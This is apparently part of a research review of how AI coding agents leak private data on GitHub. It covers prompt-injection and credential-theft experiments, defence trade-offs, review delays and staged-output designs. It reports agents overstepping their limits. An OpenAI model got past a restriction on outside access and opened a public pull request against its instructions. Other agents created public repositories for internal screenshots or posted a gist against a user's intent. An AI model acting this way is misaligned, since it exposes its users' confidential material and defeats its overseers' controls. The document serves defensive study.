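| Run the agent only for trusted authors | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
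| Combine the token, command and Markdown defences | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Add the trusted-author rule to that combination | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the agent could no longer merge, all nine attacks still worked and the agent completed one fewer useful task. The test's design made this result almost certain, because none of the attacks needed a merge. The result is still a useful warning to teams that feel safe because their agent can only comment or propose changes. The experiment did not include a human merge reviewer.

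The token setting offered the best trade-off between security and usefulness. GitHub's standard step for copying a repository to a workflow's machine leaves a token on disk, and changing one line prevents this. The change stopped three of the four thefts without causing any useful tasks to fail. The fourth targeted Gemini's API key, which the agent's own program held in memory.

Restricting the agent's commands stopped all four thefts, because the attacks used those commands to find the credentials. It also prevented the agent from doing one ordinary review task that needed the same commands. The restriction did not improve the agent's judgement, since an agent can ignore a flaw without running commands. It blocked only the commands that the researchers tried, and they do not rule out other ways to reach a credential.

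The configuration files are written in Markdown, and removing Markdown files stopped all six attacks that relied on them. But it also hides legitimate documentation changes from the agent. Some agents load instructions from other file types too, and the researchers did not test whether an attacker could use those.

Running the agent only for trusted authors stopped every attack because every attack in the test came from an outsider. Under this rule, a public project that wants help from strangers would have to review their work without the agent. The rule also would not protect against a malicious configuration file that someone had already merged.

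Isbarov and colleagues recommend combining the token, command and Markdown defences for projects that want automatic review of outside contributions. In this test, restricting commands alone also stopped all four thefts and still allowed four useful tasks, so a team concerned only with leaks would have gained nothing by adding the other two. Those two mostly protect the agent's judgement, though they might also help against thefts the researchers did not try.

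These numbers are small: a drop from five useful tasks to four is a difference of one task, and the defences might have ranked differently on another set of tasks. The defences limited what the agent could read or do, or stopped it from running, but none of them examined what it was about to post.

The researchers discuss human approval of each workflow run but do not score it. If a maintainer refuses to start the agent, the attack cannot happen, but the project also gets no automatic review of that pull request. If the maintainer agrees, the agent runs with the same weaknesses. Someone who approves a run after a quick look at the code could easily miss a harmful sentence in a configuration file.

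### Newer models and agents that write code

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 refused every theft and every attack on judgement that Isbarov and colleagues tried on them, whether or not the request was in a configuration file. Older models from the same companies often complied with requests in configuration files. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model tested, complied with all the configuration-file attacks, so teams could not assume that a recent model would protect them.

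Five runs are also too few to show that a model is safe. The researchers calculate that a model that resisted an attack in all five could still fail up to 43% of the time, and one that failed all five could be failing only 57% of the time. They used fixed attacks for the main results, but a determined attacker can keep changing the text, as Fendley and colleagues' tool does. In GitLost, a slight rewording turned a refusal into a leak. The published workflow settings for GitLost name Claude Opus 4.6, according to mcp.directory.

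A more basic limit of these experiments is that many of the agents reviewed other people's pull requests or answered issues. The Invariant agent is the clearest example of one that opened a pull request itself. Strangers can reach review agents more easily because opening a pull request may be enough to start one, whereas someone with write access usually has to give a coding agent such as Copilot its task.

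The configuration-file attacks also apply poorly to agents that write code, because an agent that starts from the main branch would not normally load a file from a stranger's unmerged branch. Planted issues threaten such an agent more directly, since it has to read a bug report to fix the bug. In GitInject's tests, however, issues asking for a GitHub token failed with every agent, and only Cline, running on the small GPT-4o mini model, listed private repositories. The evidence that a stranger can make a code-writing agent leak therefore comes more from Invariant's demonstration and the Copilot attack in Comment and Control.

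On the other hand, agents that write code have more ways to publish what they read. The experiments do not measure how often such agents would leak data during normal work, with or without an attacker.

The vulnerable components are widely used. Isbarov and colleagues searched GitHub in September 2026 and found about 30,300 workflow files that mention Anthropic's Claude Code Action, about 2,200 that mention Codex, and about 1,600 that mention Gemini. The search does not show how many of these workflows let outsiders start the agent or give it access to something worth stealing.

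Attackers have already tried similar methods outside experiments. Microsoft (2026) began its research after seeing prompt injection attempts in public repositories that used agents from several vendors. One attacker hid instructions in a part of an issue that a browser does not display but a model reads. These attempts are not evidence of a leak, but a team with a vulnerable workflow cannot count on researchers finding the vulnerability before attackers do.

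## Leaks that have happened in ordinary use

Agents have also published private material when nobody was attacking them. In the first case below, outsiders read and used the material.

### The method in pull request 287

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described problems with an unreleased model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI tested the model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Each step adjusts the small model slightly to fit its training data better.

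*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by Prime Intellect, whose agents also competed, explains the speedrun's rules. Competitors all train the same model on the same data, and can change only the optimizer, which is the procedure that adjusts the model during training, and some related settings. The record goes to the entry that reaches a fixed level of error in the fewest training steps, as long as the result is unlikely to be luck.

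OpenAI's model found a better way to set the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. Its method, PowerCool, lowers the learning rate along a power-law curve, and OpenAI says it led to a significant improvement.

OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the competition's instructions tell people to submit results as a pull request on GitHub. The model followed the competition's instructions, got past a restriction on outside access and opened pull request 287 on the competition's public repository. Nobody had written those instructions to trick an agent. Many public projects have similar directions for contributors, so an agent can face conflicting instructions without any prompt injection.

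OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but several competitors had already seen it and used the method in their own entries. Six successive record submissions cite it, at 3,030, 2,990, 2,930, 2,925, 2,900 and 2,890 steps.

This is close to a direct test of whether rejecting a pull request can prevent a leak. OpenAI closed the request, but a maintainer's refusal to merge it would have achieved no more. The change stayed out of the project, and the idea spread anyway. OpenAI could not revoke a training method as it could a password. Competitors who understood PowerCool no longer needed the pull request, and each new record that used the method made it public again.

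One of the six records came from another company's model. Prime Intellect had let Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 compete for about two weeks. According to OpenAI, Opus saw pull request 287, built on its discoveries and credited it in the final result. This is consistent with Prime Intellect's description, in which the agents could read the competition's current pull requests and needed other people's records to keep improving. The settings Prime Intellect lists for Opus's 2,930-step record include a power of 1.2 for the learning rate.

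Prime Intellect announced that record on 14 May, so OpenAI's model must have opened its pull request before then. By the time OpenAI published its account, competitors had been building on the leaked method for more than two months.

The citations show that the method spread, but not how much it helped. Opus combined it with several techniques from other competitors. Prime Intellect asked Claude to write a thank-you note to the community, and the note names nine other pull requests but not 287. The harm to OpenAI may also have been small, since this was a training trick for a very small model. A company could lose much more if its agent published the design of an unreleased product in the same way.

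The case is weak evidence of how often ordinary coding agents do this. OpenAI had built this model to be unusually persistent, and its earlier models gave up on the pull request when they faced the same restriction.

A barrier before publication helps only if the agent cannot get around it. OpenAI had such a barrier, and it failed. The company then paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows a whole session, looks for signs that the model is bypassing a constraint, and can pause the work and alert the user. Unlike a merge reviewer, this monitor can act before the agent posts anything. OpenAI tested it on a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The company reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones and missed only low-severity actions, but it gives no numbers.

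OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well during long sessions, and it trained the new model to do better. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, doubts that the model had simply forgotten its limits and thinks it put completing the task above its instructions. If he is right, repeating "post only to Slack" more often would not have been a reliable fix. He also notes that OpenAI does not explain why its earlier safeguards caught the incident only afterwards.

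### Screenshots that agents published for reviewers

OpenAI's model broke an explicit instruction, but in the largest set of cases without an attacker, the agents were trying to do what developers had asked. Much of the code under review in those cases was private.

Glow's *PixelLeak*, which the security company published on 29 September 2026, reports more than 13,000 internal images in over 900 public GitHub repositories. They came from developers at more than 300 organisations. The cause was a small gap in GitHub's tools:

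1. A developer asked an agent to change something on a screen, such as the layout of a form, and to show reviewers how it looked before and after.
2. The agent took the screenshots but could not attach them to the pull request. Agents usually work from a command line, where GitHub's official tool, called gh, could only write text. A person could drag the image into the page in a browser.
3. Storing the images in the private repository didn't work either, because reviewers would see broken images in the pull request.
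4. The agent created a public repository, put the screenshots there and linked to them from the pull request.

The third step explains why the images had to be public. When someone opens a pull request, GitHub fetches the linked images anonymously, not with the reviewer's permissions, so they appear for the reviewer only if anyone on the internet can open them. The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub* (2026) adds that developers had been asking GitHub for command-line attachments since 2020.

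The agents published the screenshots because reviewers needed to see them. Requiring more evidence before approving a change would have given the agents more reasons to publish screenshots. Keeping the code and the pull request private did not prevent this, because the agents could also write outside the private repository.

Merge review came too late here as well, and the reviewer had little reason to suspect anything. The pull request contained the screenshots he had asked for, and he could have noticed the leak only by checking where they were stored.

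At one software vendor, agents working for several engineers began posting screenshots publicly in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill, which is a file of instructions that an agent can load for later tasks, and were using it for every ticket. They uploaded more than a thousand screenshots and screen recordings, along with written summaries of features that were weeks or months from release. Reviewers presumably looked at many of the agents' pull requests during this time.

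#### What the images contained

At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to check a fix to an internal billing screen. The agent posted screenshots that showed billing records for a utility company involved in the fix. The screenshots were still public when Glow contacted the manufacturer.

Other images, from a financial services firm, showed its internal treasury console and a withdrawal screen for a named client. Two recordings demonstrated the console that staff use to move money. An outsider could learn from these how the firm's internal systems work, even if no password was visible.

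In 93% of the cases, the images were in a repository that an employee had created under a personal username, so a security team that checked only the company's own GitHub organisation would have missed them. Glow advises companies to start their search with the list of people who commit to their private repositories, including people who have left. It also recommends looking beyond ordinary files, because images attached to a software release don't appear in the repository's file list.

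Automated scanning offers little help with screenshots, because the usual scanners only process text. They can't detect a customer's name or a password in an image, so they could approve an upload that a person would recognise as confidential within seconds.

#### The laboratory test

Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code running Opus 5. The researchers set up a private repository containing a Minesweeper game, then asked the agent to change the header's colour and show the result. The agent created a second, public repository for its two screenshots.

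In its recorded reasoning, the agent noted that images from the private repository would appear broken. It also had to keep every file except the game's single web page out of that repository. It concluded that it had to store the images elsewhere, "so I created a new public repo". The reasoning that Glow quotes includes nothing about whether outsiders should see the images.

The test shows that an agent can take this route without an attacker or any instruction to publish, but not how often agents do so, because Glow describes a single run with one model. The rule about extra files made the workaround more likely by ruling out one alternative. The agent could still have asked the developer to add the images in a browser, or described the change in words.

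Heaton (2026) argues in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* that the agents had broken no rule. They had permission to create repositories and used it to reach their goal. This makes PixelLeak more relevant to ordinary teams than the OpenAI case, because many developers give their agents similar permissions and few will have thought to forbid this use.

#### How much of the count comes from agents

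Glow sells software that it says can stop agents from taking such actions, so it gains if companies worry about them. The Hacker News points out that Glow has not published how it found or counted the images. Glow has also not named the affected organisations, according to *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026), so the individual cases are hard to check.

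The claim that agents posted the images is the hardest to verify. Glow says every case it investigated began with a developer asking an agent to demonstrate a visual change, but it does not say how many of the 13,000 images it traced to such a request. Its headline figure also refers to images published "by developers".

kody-w (2026) explains in *The Attribution Problem* that Claude Code takes the name and email address for its commits from the developer's Git settings, so they appear under the developer's name. Claude Code sometimes adds a line crediting itself as a co-author, but that line doesn't show how much of the work each of them did. An outsider looking at a public repository may therefore be unable to tell whether the developer or the agent created it.

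A tool called gitshot, which uploads screenshots for code review, adds to the uncertainty. About a third of the affected organisations had developers who ran it. By default it puts the images in a public repository, and its documentation warns about this. Glow reports that at several large organisations the agent found the tool and used it to get around the missing feature. But people can run gitshot too, and some may have overlooked the warning.

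According to Heaton's summary, The Hacker News independently found about 130 public repositories that gitshot had created. It also confirmed from the tool's code that images go to a public repository under the user's personal account by default. This supports Glow's explanation of how images became public through gitshot, but the check covers only a small part of the 900 repositories and cannot show who ran the tool.

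There is good evidence that agents have published internal screenshots. It includes a recorded test, a tool whose code outsiders have checked, and a vendor whose written instructions for agents still include the method. The total of 13,000 is much less certain as a count of what agents did. It also can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many screenshots agents handled safely over the same period.

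The total also does not measure how many images strangers saw. At least one outside party, Glow's researchers, opened some of them. According to The Hacker News, Glow has not said whether anyone else downloaded them. This makes PixelLeak weaker evidence of harm than pull request 287, where competitors cited what they had copied. Heaton advises companies to assume that someone has copied any screenshot that was public. That is sensible when deciding which passwords to change, but it is not evidence that anyone copied the screenshots.

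#### GitHub's attachment feature

GitHub added an "--attach" option to gh in version 2.99.0 on 1 September 2026, eight days before Glow began to contact the affected organisations. The option uploads an image or video directly to an issue, pull request or comment, and GitHub says that coding agents can use it as well. An agent working in a private repository can now show reviewers a screenshot without creating a public repository.

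If the missing feature was the main cause, the number of new public screenshots should have fallen as developers updated gh. Monthly counts from before and after September would test this. Some agents will probably keep uploading screenshots publicly, because saved skills with instructions to use a public repository still work. The option also requires write access to the repository and does not work on GitHub Enterprise Server, which companies run on their own machines. It does not remove images that are already public.

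The new option makes an accidental leak on a public repository slightly easier. Suppose an agent is fixing a public charting library and tests its fix on the company's real sales figures. It can now attach the resulting chart to the pull request with one command, and outsiders can see the figures before a reviewer does.

### Leaks outside pull requests

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (7 April 2026) describes a simpler case. An employee asked an earlier version of the model to prepare code-related material for internal use, and the model posted it as a public gist, a GitHub page for sharing code or text, "against the user's intent". Anthropic classes this as reckless leaking of internal technical material.

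Anthropic had access to the model's work and the user's request, so it is clear who posted the material, unlike in PixelLeak. Anthropic's description shows that the material was exposed, but not that an outsider read it. The case also shows that an agent can easily publish something without proposing a change to a project. A gist has no merge step, so a rule that a person must approve every merge would not have applied.

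OpenAI has also disclosed a leak of its users' data. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reported in September that the company's agents had posted more than 50 images from ChatGPT users online. The company confirmed both the leak and the agents' part in it, so this number has a firmer basis than Glow's much larger one. It is unclear from the number alone how many people saw the images or whether a pull request was involved, so the incident is evidence that agents leak data without an attacker, but it does not test merge review.

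## How fast public material is copied and how slowly it is reviewed

Merge review happens after publication, so to keep a leak from being copied, the reviewer would have to notice and delete it before anyone else got to it. Outsiders can find a leaked key within minutes, but reviewers often take hours. Many agent pull requests get no comment from anyone except the person who started the agent.

### Experiments with planted keys

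Researchers measure copying by creating a working key to an account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, publishing it on GitHub as bait, and logging every attempt to use it. Criminals want such keys because they can use them to run computers at the account owner's expense, for instance to mine cryptocurrency.

Comparitech's *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute* reports that attackers took one minute to find and use AWS keys posted on GitHub. *It takes hackers 1 minute to find and abuse credentials* (2020), a news report on that test, adds that the researchers published keys in several repositories and watched the attackers through AWS's logs. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* describes a similar test by Cybenari, in which someone used the token after 127 seconds. In a short report for the SANS Internet Storm Center, a contributor says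 he received so many alerts within minutes of posting a key that he turned them off. Almost all the attempts to use the key came from one company, so fast copying isn't always criminal.

Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026), a larger and more recent test, found a slightly longer delay. The company made 75 throwaway repositories public, each containing a live AWS key, for set times ranging from 60 seconds to 12 hours, and then hid them again. The earliest use of a key came after six minutes, and most first uses came around minute eight. No outsider used a key from the 15 repositories that were public for only 60 seconds.

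Codatus found that outsiders used the keys 139 times. One operation made 126 of those uses and only checked whether keys from 32 repositories still worked. Someone running an open-source secret scanner made another eight. The remaining five came from a single machine that began listing the computers and databases in the accounts. Copying was fast when it happened, but even if these three groups never used the same key, outsiders used keys from at most 42 of the 75 repositories.

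The delay probably comes from how outsiders find new material. peternovakdev, who ran the Codatus test, thinks scanners watch GitHub's public events feed, which lists activity in public repositories. According to ramimac.me's *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys*, GitHub delays this feed slightly to give its own secret detection a chance to find secrets before attackers do. But a reviewer can't rely on having six minutes. Codatus made private repositories public, whereas an agent usually pushes to one that is already public, as Comparitech did when its key lasted one minute.

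These tests also measure the first use of a key, which can come long after the first copy. The SANS contributor suspected that a crawler had collected some keys days before anyone tried them. In the Codatus test, two scanning services emailed the company about keys they had found in the repositories, but Codatus could not link either service to any of the 139 uses in its log.

### Copies of code and text

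Nobody has a comparable measurement for source code or customer data, because copying a paragraph does not trigger an alert. There is still plenty of evidence that outsiders collect this material. UpGuard's *Identity and Access Misstep* (2020) describes a public repository where an Amazon engineer had put personal identity documents, passwords and keys. UpGuard, a security company, runs a monitoring system that flagged the repository half an hour after the upload. It reported the exposure to Amazon, but a less scrupulous company with the same system could have kept the documents.

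Other outsiders copy everything without looking for anything private. GitHub Archive, an independent project, records public activity on GitHub and lets anyone download the records. Ash used it to study 802,979 merged pull requests in *What I learned analyzing 800K GitHub pull requests*. Researchers have built AIDev, a dataset of 930,292 agent pull requests from 116,211 repositories. For the more popular repositories, it includes the pull requests' descriptions and comments, where an agent might quote a private chat.

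Deletion protects material from people who arrive later, but not from those who already have a copy, as two studies show. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, used AIDev's records of 404 repositories. When he went back to GitHub for more data in June 2026, he could no longer access 33 of them, but their agent pull requests were still in AIDev. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, chose 3,000 repositories and then downloaded their full pull request histories. They could not find 140 of the repositories because the owners had since deleted, hidden or renamed them.

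### What survives a clean-up

A reviewer who finds a leak on GitHub can remove it in several ways, and most leave something behind. For example, a force-push replaces the commits on a branch with new ones, but people can still open the old commits on GitHub if they know their identifiers, the strings of letters and digits that Git assigns to commits. The pull request's page normally shows the old identifier after a force-push.

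| Clean-up step | What outsiders may still find |
|---|---|
| Close the pull request | The description, comments and commits |
| Edit a description or comment | The earlier text in the edit history, unless someone deletes that too |
| Delete a comment | The text in notification emails |
| Force-push the branch | The old commits, by their identifiers |
| Delete the branch | Its commits, through the pull request |
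| Make the repository private | Public forks that already existed |

None of these steps affects copies that outsiders have saved elsewhere. In the Codatus test, 38 of the 139 uses came after the company made the repository private again. The busiest operation kept checking its captured keys for a day.

### How long agent pull requests wait

The best-studied set of agent pull requests is the part of AIDev that covers repositories with more than 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. It contains 33,596 requests from December 2024 to July 2025. In *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) calculated how long each agent's requests typically stayed open before someone merged or closed them.

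| Agent | Median time until merged or closed | Share merged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | About 1 minute | 82.6% |
| Cursor | 54 minutes | 65.2% |
| Claude Code | About 2 hours | 59.0% |
| Devin | About 9 hours | 53.8% |
| GitHub Copilot | 13 hours | 43.0% |

When a Codex pull request is merged in one minute, probably nobody reviewed it on GitHub. Across all five agents, Russo found that projects merged 57.7% of accepted requests within six minutes. Accepted requests that received a review or comment, including comments by bots, took a median of 2.2 hours.

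Some of the fastest merges may be safer than they look, because a Codex user can read the changes in private before opening the pull request and then merge it at once. GitHub's records would look the same if the user had read nothing.

Waiting times have since increased. Agarwal and colleagues followed agent pull requests until February 2026 and found their median time to merge rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours. The median for human requests rose from about five hours to eight. Smaller projects may still merge agent requests much faster. *Testing with Coding Agents*, a study of 391 Java repositories, most of them small, found a median of 0.6 hours for requests with agent involvement and 9.7 hours for human ones.

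Merge times leave out rejected requests, and a reviewer who noticed a leak would presumably reject the request. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied agents' attempts to make software faster. The median successful attempt closed after 1.2 hours, and the median rejected one after 24.3 hours. Devin closed 37 of its own requests after a week without activity. The median time between opening and closing these was almost nine days, and no person had written anything in 26 of them. A leak in one of those 26 would have been public for more than a week.

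Company teams may be slower to start reviewing. LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) found that pull requests from agents waited 5.3 times as long for a review to begin as those written without AI. LinearB sells tools for measuring development teams, but its sample covers 8.1 million pull requests from 4,800 teams. Its finding is compatible with the fast merges on GitHub, because pull requests merged without review have no review wait to measure.

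### How many requests a person looks at

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no review activity on 61% of the 33,596 agent pull requests in AIDev. Other AI systems did all the reviewing on more than half of the rest, so a person took part in only 16% of the total. Watanabe and colleagues, who counted more kinds of feedback, put the share with human involvement at 22%.

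Some of that participation wouldn't reveal a leak. Of the human comments that Duma and colleagues examined, 28% were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a formatting error, and 7% were commands to other automated systems. The rest included real criticism but also short notes such as "thanks".

Many projects never had the careful review needed to catch a leak. When Duma and colleagues compared agent and human pull requests from the same repositories, they found that a person had commented on 30% of the agents' requests and 31% of the humans'. Agents have increased the amount of material that goes through this weak review.

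Agarwal and colleagues report that the share of merged agent requests without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the rate for human requests. But they count a request as reviewed even if the only person in the discussion is its author (for agent requests, the developer who ran the agent). On average across projects, that was true of 40.1% of agent requests and 21.5% of human ones. The developer who ran the agent may be the best reviewer for finding leaks, since he knows which files and chats the agent could read, whereas a colleague might not recognise a customer's name.

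*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses a stricter test, a formal review by someone other than the author. In AI developers' repositories up to June 2026, people reviewed about 80% of merged requests without signs of AI use, and the rate was typically eight percentage points lower for requests with such signs. For accounts that merged at least 300 requests in a quarter, usually with automation, the rate fell below 30%. Those accounts already had a rate of only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were common, so agents can't explain all of the difference.

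### What reviewers look for

A person who reviews a pull request promptly may still miss a leak. GitHub offers a ten-minute routine for reviewing agents' work. The reviewer looks at the list of files, checks changes to the automated tests, searches for duplicated code, follows one important path through the program and asks for evidence that the fix works. The reviewer also checks whether an automated workflow prints secrets in its logs. The routine is reasonable for deciding whether to merge a change, but it doesn't include checking the description, comments or test data for private information, so a reviewer could complete it without seeing a customer's name in the description.

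Reviewers also have more to read. GitHub points out that one developer can start a dozen agent sessions in a morning, while human review capacity has not grown. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that regular contributors' median code output rose by 183% between early 2024 and mid-2026. Over the same period, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for pull requests that used AI and 46% for the others. The drop is consistent with reviewers paying less attention to each line, though it could also mean the code is cleaner.

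Reviewers' attention also varies with the type of change. Agarwal and colleagues found that, among projects that merged some requests without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Reviewing tests less often makes sense for keeping faults out of the product, because a bad test rarely harms users. But it is the wrong priority for preventing leaks, because an agent that needs realistic test data might copy it from a real customer's file.

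### The chance of a copy before review

A simple calculation shows how much a faster reviewer could help. It is only illustrative, and the copying rates are invented. If outsiders copy the material at a constant average rate, the chance that at least one of them does so before the reviewer removes it is

1 − exp(−rate × delay)

Here the rate is the average number of copies per hour, the delay is the number of hours until removal, and exp is the exponential function. At one copy per hour and a delay of ten minutes (one sixth of an hour), the result is 1 − exp(−1/6), or about 15%.

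| Average copying rate | Copied within 10 minutes | Copied within 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Once every 10 minutes | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| Once an hour | 15% | Over 99.9% |
| Once a day | 0.7% | 28% |
| Once a month | 0.02% | 1.1% |

Keys on GitHub probably belong near the top of the table. Text in a project that few people follow may belong near the bottom, where even a slow reviewer would usually be in time. The ten-minute column is optimistic, because someone would have to notice and remove the leak in less time than most agent pull requests take to be merged.

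The rate of copying isn't constant in practice. If new material doesn't reach scanners for the first six minutes, and a reviewer removes it after ten, scanners have only four minutes to copy it. At an average of one copy every ten minutes, this lowers the chance of a copy from 63% to 33%. Notification emails raise the chance, because they go out almost at once. If nobody notices the leak, the material stays public, so even a low copying rate eventually makes a copy likely.

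### Keys can be replaced

A copied key is useless once its owner cancels it, so even after a key has been copied, the reviewer can prevent damage by cancelling it before someone misuses it. SANS Internet Storm Center advises people who have posted an AWS key to start by creating a new one and deactivating the old one. Cleaning up the branch first leaves strangers with a working key for longer.

If a repository is taken offline before its exposed keys are revoked, anyone who has already copied the keys can still use them. According to devtake, a public repository at CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had exposed administrator keys to three of the government's AWS accounts for six months. The agency took the repository offline within a day of hearing about it, but the keys kept working for another 48 hours.

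Automatic measures can help, but their speed varies. In the Codatus test, GitHub detected the keys and reported them to AWS, which removed their most dangerous permissions. This happened between 4.5 and 9 hours after publication, long after the first outsiders had arrived. In ramimac.me's test on GitLab, AWS restricted the key after 22 seconds, once the author had turned on GitLab's secret detection. A team can't assume it will get the faster result.

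Replacing a leaked key makes copies of it useless, but there is no similar fix for source code, customer data or ideas, so the full loss may occur the first time someone copies them. Kroll's *Credentials on Code Repositories* mentions hackers who reportedly found source code that a large conglomerate had uploaded by accident, and threatened to sell the company's sensitive information. The company could not make the code useless to them. OpenAI had the same problem with the training method in pull request 287.

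### The value of finding a leak early

Early detection still helps, because it may let the owner cancel a key while strangers are only checking that it works, as they were in almost all the uses Codatus recorded. It also reduces the number of people who get a copy. A customer's name that three people received by email is a smaller problem than one in a dataset that researchers around the world have downloaded, and the company can warn the customer sooner.

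Automated reviewers could make detection faster. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that AI systems typically posted their first review between one and five minutes after an agent opened a pull request, although Copilot's reviews took a median of almost 18 minutes. A team could set up such a system to look for private material and alert someone at once. That might be faster than the six minutes in the Codatus test, but not the one minute in Comparitech's, and the recipient would still have to act on the alert.

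The largest gain from catching a leak early may be stopping the next one. If someone at the software vendor in Glow's report had noticed the first public repository of screenshots on the day an agent created it, the vendor could have stopped the method from spreading to other agents and kept most of the images private.

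## Keeping agent output as an unposted draft

A team can avoid publishing unreviewed work by having the agent stop at an unposted draft. A GitHub draft pull request is not enough on a public repository, because outsiders can read it.

Opening an agent's pull request as a draft prevents a premature merge, but it does not hide a customer's name in the description. GitHub Agentic Workflows, the system Noma tested in GitLost, opens pull requests as drafts by default, and the agent cannot override the team's draft setting, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*.

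A real draft is a patch (a file that lists changes to code), the text of a comment, or a branch that outsiders cannot read. Staged output is agent output that stays in a private file or record until a person or program decides whether to post it.

### Where a draft stays private

The simplest place to keep an agent's output as a draft is the developer's own machine, where the agent can commit its work to a local branch that nobody else can read until someone pushes it. The list of changes that Codex shows in the cloud is also a private draft, but the list in Claude Code's cloud version is not, at least on a public repository, because the agent has already pushed its branch.

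A person who approves a list of changes should publish only those changes, because pushing the agent's branch would also publish any file the agent added and later deleted. Copying the approved changes into a single new commit avoids this.

Review comments can also stay unposted at first. On GitHub, a reviewer can write several comments on a pull request and submit them together, and outsiders cannot read them until then. A developer could have an agent write a review this way, delete a sentence about a customer and then submit the rest. This only helps if somebody reads the comments before they are submitted. Agentic Workflows also collects an agent's review comments, but by default it submits them as a batch without waiting for anyone, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*.

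An artifact is a file that a GitHub Actions workflow saves, such as a test report or a patch. GitHub's *Downloading workflow artifacts* states that anyone who is signed in and has read access to the repository can download its artifacts, which on a public repository means every GitHub user. A team might still think of an artifact as private because it doesn't appear in the code or the pull request. GitHub keeps artifacts for 90 days by default. Since GitHub (2023) released a new version of the feature, people have been able to download an artifact as soon as the workflow uploads it.

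Outsiders look in these files. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, noted that anyone can access the artifacts of open-source projects and set out to scan them for secrets. Outsiders can also read the workflow logs of public repositories. They must log in to view a run, according to GitHub's *Using workflow run logs*, but anyone can create an account.

| Where the agent's output waits | Who can read it |
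|---|---|
| Draft pull request or pushed branch on a public repository | Anyone |
| Unpushed branch or patch on a developer's machine | The developer |
| Codex's list of changes | The user |
| Unsubmitted review comments | The account that wrote them |
| Artifact or log in a public repository | Anyone with a GitHub account |
| Artifact or log in a private repository | People with access to that repository |

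### How GitHub Agentic Workflows delays its writes

Agentic Workflows, which GitHub (2026) released as a public preview in June, is a detailed example of staging. GitHub's software turns a team's description of a task into a workflow with several separate jobs. GitHub's *Security Architecture* explains how they fit together:

1. The agent runs with permission to read from GitHub but not to write to it. A planted instruction therefore cannot make it push or comment directly.
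2. To post something, the agent calls a tool that records the request in a file. For a comment, the record includes the text. Nothing has changed in the issue yet.
3. When the agent finishes, its job uploads the file as an artifact.
4. A separate job, also without write permission, has an AI model look for threats in the requests and in any patch. If it finds one, or if the check itself fails to run, the workflow stops without posting.
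5. Another job has permission to write. It checks the requests, cleans up their text and posts them.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) defines a fixed order of steps for the last job. The job first checks the format of each request and counts the requests of each type. Then it removes dangerous content from the text, filters links, and confirms that the agent may write to the chosen repository. It contacts GitHub only after these steps.

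The team chooses which kinds of writes to allow and how many of each. By default, an agent with the relevant permissions can create one issue, one comment, one pull request and ten review comments per run. These limits work better against spam than against leaks, because a single issue can hold 65,000 characters of text and ten attachments of up to 1 MB each. If the team configures no outputs, the agent can still post one issue, because GitHub turns that on automatically.

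The separation does fix a weakness that several of the earlier attacks exploited, which was that the agent could find a valuable token on its own machine. GitHub keeps the key for the AI model in a separate program that passes the agent's requests along, so the agent cannot read or publish the key. Teams can undo part of this, though. According to GitHub, they can give the agent direct write permission or add their own jobs, and those do not get all the protections of the standard route.

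### Waiting for a program or for a person

By default, Agentic Workflows holds staged output only for automated checks. GitHub states that outputs a team has configured may publish content automatically, and that the team's settings determine whether review is required.

According to InfoQ, the workflow that Noma tested in the GitLost case used the add-comment tool, which is one of the staged outputs. The agent requested a comment containing text from a private repository, and the system posted it, so the agent did not need to write to GitHub directly. Because teams can turn off the AI threat check, the case is stronger evidence against relying on staging in general than against that check.

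Even when it is on, the check is poorly suited to this kind of leak. GitHub's *Threat Detection* lists three things that it looks for by default:

- prompt injection
- leaked credentials
- malicious changes to code

The introductory file of a private repository is not a credential or a malicious change. The check might still detect that someone had manipulated the agent, but in GitLost the agent's comment answered a question in the issue, which was the workflow's purpose. If an agent quotes a customer's complaint by accident, there is no manipulation to detect.

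The checking model also cannot look at the repositories. It receives the proposed posts, the patch and the workflow's instructions, so a paragraph copied from a private repository may look exactly like one copied from a public repository. By default, the check runs on the same AI engine as the agent, so it could miss the same things the agent misses. Teams can choose another engine, tell the model to look for additional things such as internal web addresses, or add their own content scanners.

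GitHub acknowledges these limits in its specification. It rates scanning for known patterns as a medium-strength protection against leaked credentials, because new formats can get past it, and rates manual inspection of suspicious patterns as high-strength.

A team can require that inspection. GitHub describes an optional setting that pauses the posting job until a designated reviewer approves it. The pause comes after the automated checks, and GitHub's systems enforce it, so the agent cannot skip it. With this setting, a reviewer could have read the GitLost comment before it appeared in the issue and asked why it described a private repository.

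### When the staged output is already public

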